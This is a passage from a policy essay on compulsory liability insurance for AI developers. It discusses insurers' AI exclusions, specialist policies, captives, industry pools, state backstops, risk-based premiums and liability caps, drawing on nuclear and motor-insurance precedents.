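The high cost of capital is a real objection to a large insurance requirement, because it could push premiums far above the expected harm and stop useful work. Trout accepts part of this objection and argues that a cap much above $200 billion would mostly make developers do less rather than take more care.

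### What insurers were selling in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they did not mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such policies, and insurers had not priced in this risk.

American insurers have since begun to remove it. An optional standard exclusion for generative AI became available in January 2026 (Jones Day, 2026). According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators approved over 80 per cent of the requests. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a firm could lose its cover because of an allegation alone. Some insurers may never use the exclusions they obtained, and AIG said it had no plans to. But *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes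 Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, July 2026) describes growing interest in three standard exclusions, and *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, November 2026) reports that they were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

Specialist insurers have started to sell separate AI policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Some of these policies insure something other than liability. Munich Re's, for example, pays when a model's performance falls below an agreed level.

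The largest developers can buy more cover, but not nearly enough for a catastrophe. In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic warned in its autumn 2026 securities filing that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

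### Could developers meet a duty to insure?

A large developer could probably meet a duty to hold about $300 million of cover now, but it could not buy the $15 billion in the example, which is fifty times as much.

The market for AI insurance may grow. Abraham and Sharkey, who are sceptical of a single strict rule for AI, expect worries about insuring it to prove exaggerated, because insurers already pay some AI claims and a separate market for cyber insurance developed in a similar way. But cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, according to CSIS. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. This forecast is optimistic, and its authors have a stake in the result. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, and several others work for insurers and brokers.

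A duty to insure could therefore start near the amount of cover that insurers already sell, as the American nuclear law of 1957 did, and rise on a published schedule. The Act itself should set the starting amount, so that the duty doesn't depend on a later regulation that may never be issued, as happened with German gene technology.

The law would also have to define what counts as insurance. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers that a company owns and funds to cover its own risks. If the developer in the example moved $3 billion into a captive, victims could still claim no more than $10 billion in total, unless the captive bought cover from someone else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes barring captives that only hold the developer's own money.

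The same article argues for limiting compulsory insurance to catastrophes. A company whose product often fails already loses customers, so compulsory insurance adds little for everyday errors. A company has weaker reasons to prevent a rare disaster that mostly harms people who aren't its customers and costs more than the company owns. This is a persuasive argument for a narrow duty to insure, though small AI companies may be unable to pay even for ordinary accidents. A levy on all developers could finance a guarantee fund, like the French one of 1898, to compensate victims in those cases.

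### Pools and state backing

Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. Above that, governments would have to provide most of the money. Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens, and a mutual insurer that the leading developers would own together. CSIS describes a possible system in which each developer would carry or insure the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would backstop both.

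A pool gets more money to victims but can weaken each member's incentive to prevent accidents. The German accident associations had this weakness too. Suppose five developers like the one in the example form a $20 billion pool, with each contributing $4 billion after an accident. Victims would receive $20.5 billion, about twice what a single uninsured developer could pay. The developer that caused the accident would pay the first $500 million and its $4 billion contribution, less than half of the $10 billion it would lose without the pool.

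Members of a small pool have a strong reason to watch each other, because each could lose $4 billion through a rival's mistake. Trout points to the American nuclear industry, where a mutual insurer requires its members to join an institute that inspects their plants. The institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by telling the utility's board and the regulator about warnings that managers had ignored. AI developers compete much more directly than electricity companies, so they may be less willing to show each other how their models work. An inspector who works for the insurer and keeps the developers' secrets would reduce this problem.

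CSIS gives another reason for caution about the nuclear model. The United States has about a hundred power reactors, in known places and under one regulator, and an accident at one of them causes a local disaster. AI models run inside millions of business processes, and Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply over 80 per cent of the models in use. One flaw could therefore cause thousands of losses on the same day. Investors might also abandon the industry after a disaster, at the same time as the members of the pool had to find their $4 billion. Money paid in beforehand, or guaranteed by banks, would be safer than a promise to contribute later.

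Tran objects to state backing because the public would bear the losses while the companies kept the profits. Governments could defend a similar arrangement for vaccines more easily, because vaccination is clearly a public good. But the state will probably pay after a catastrophe anyway, as Japan did after Fukushima, so it would do better to agree the terms and charge for its backing in advance.

In the example, a government that promised to pay the $85 billion above the cap would be subsidizing the developer by $85 million a year. If it charged a fee of that amount, the developer would face the full expected harm of $100 million. The fee would have to fall when the developer reduced the risk, and officials would have to estimate the probability of the harm, which is the hardest part. But even a rough fee would be better than the free indemnity that Germany gave its reactors.

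### Premiums that follow each developer's risk

Raising premiums after an accident, as motor insurers can do with drivers, doesn't work for catastrophes, because a developer may have no accidents for years and then one that destroys it. Past losses also quickly become a poor guide to risk when the models keep changing.

Trout and colleagues would base premiums on tests of the developer's current systems, including simulated attacks, and on data about how customers use them. One insurer already requires firms to pass a safety standard, with outside tests every three months.

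Hypothetical scenarios can provide figures for events that have never happened. Insurers in the American terrorism programme must estimate each year what they would lose in hypothetical attacks, and AI Frontiers, a newsletter, proposes the same exercise for AI.

Such premiums are only as accurate as the insurer's information. CSIS cites a broker's analysis that insurers can't properly assess models whose developers restrict access to them, and that these are often the most dangerous models. The study also acknowledges research by the American scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and did little to make their customers more secure. To address this, CSIS proposes that licensed independent bodies verify AI systems, an idea developed by the non-profit Fathom, which sponsored the study. A statute could more simply give the insurer a right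 to test the model as a condition of compulsory cover. It could also require every developer to bear the first part of each loss itself, so that it would have a reason to prevent losses even if its premium were badly set.

### Reviewing the cap

Fixed sums go out of date, as the German aviation cap did during hyperinflation, and governments can take many years to raise them. The danger from AI may also grow quickly. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would be an eightfold increase between yearly reviews. That growth makes an estimate of the worst case unreliable after a year or two, though it doesn't make accidents eight times as costly.

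The statute could index the cap to prices automatically and require an annual public review of the insurance on offer, the incidents so far and what new models can do. The government could then raise the cap by regulation, but only parliament could lower it, which would protect victims from quiet lobbying for a lower figure. An increase should apply only to later incidents, after enough notice for developers to buy the extra cover.

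### Fault claims above the cap

The motor car Act of 1909 let claimants sue for fault to recover losses above the cap. The Paris Convention on nuclear liability does not, and Trout would follow the Convention for AI. The advantage is certainty, because an insurer knows the most it can lose and nobody has to spend years arguing about how a developer trained its model.

But insurers can have that certainty even if fault claims survive, as long as the compulsory policy doesn't cover them. In the example, victims of a careful developer would receive $15 billion from the insurer. If the developer had been careless, they could also claim its $10 billion of assets. The developer would therefore have its own money at risk even with a flat premium, which otherwise gives it the least incentive to be careful. As with reactors, the parent company should be liable for a subsidiary that owns little.

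Victims would find it hard to prove carelessness inside an AI company. A rule like the upper tier of the Montreal Convention would presume fault, so the developer would have to produce its test results and monitoring records to keep its $10 billion liability cap.
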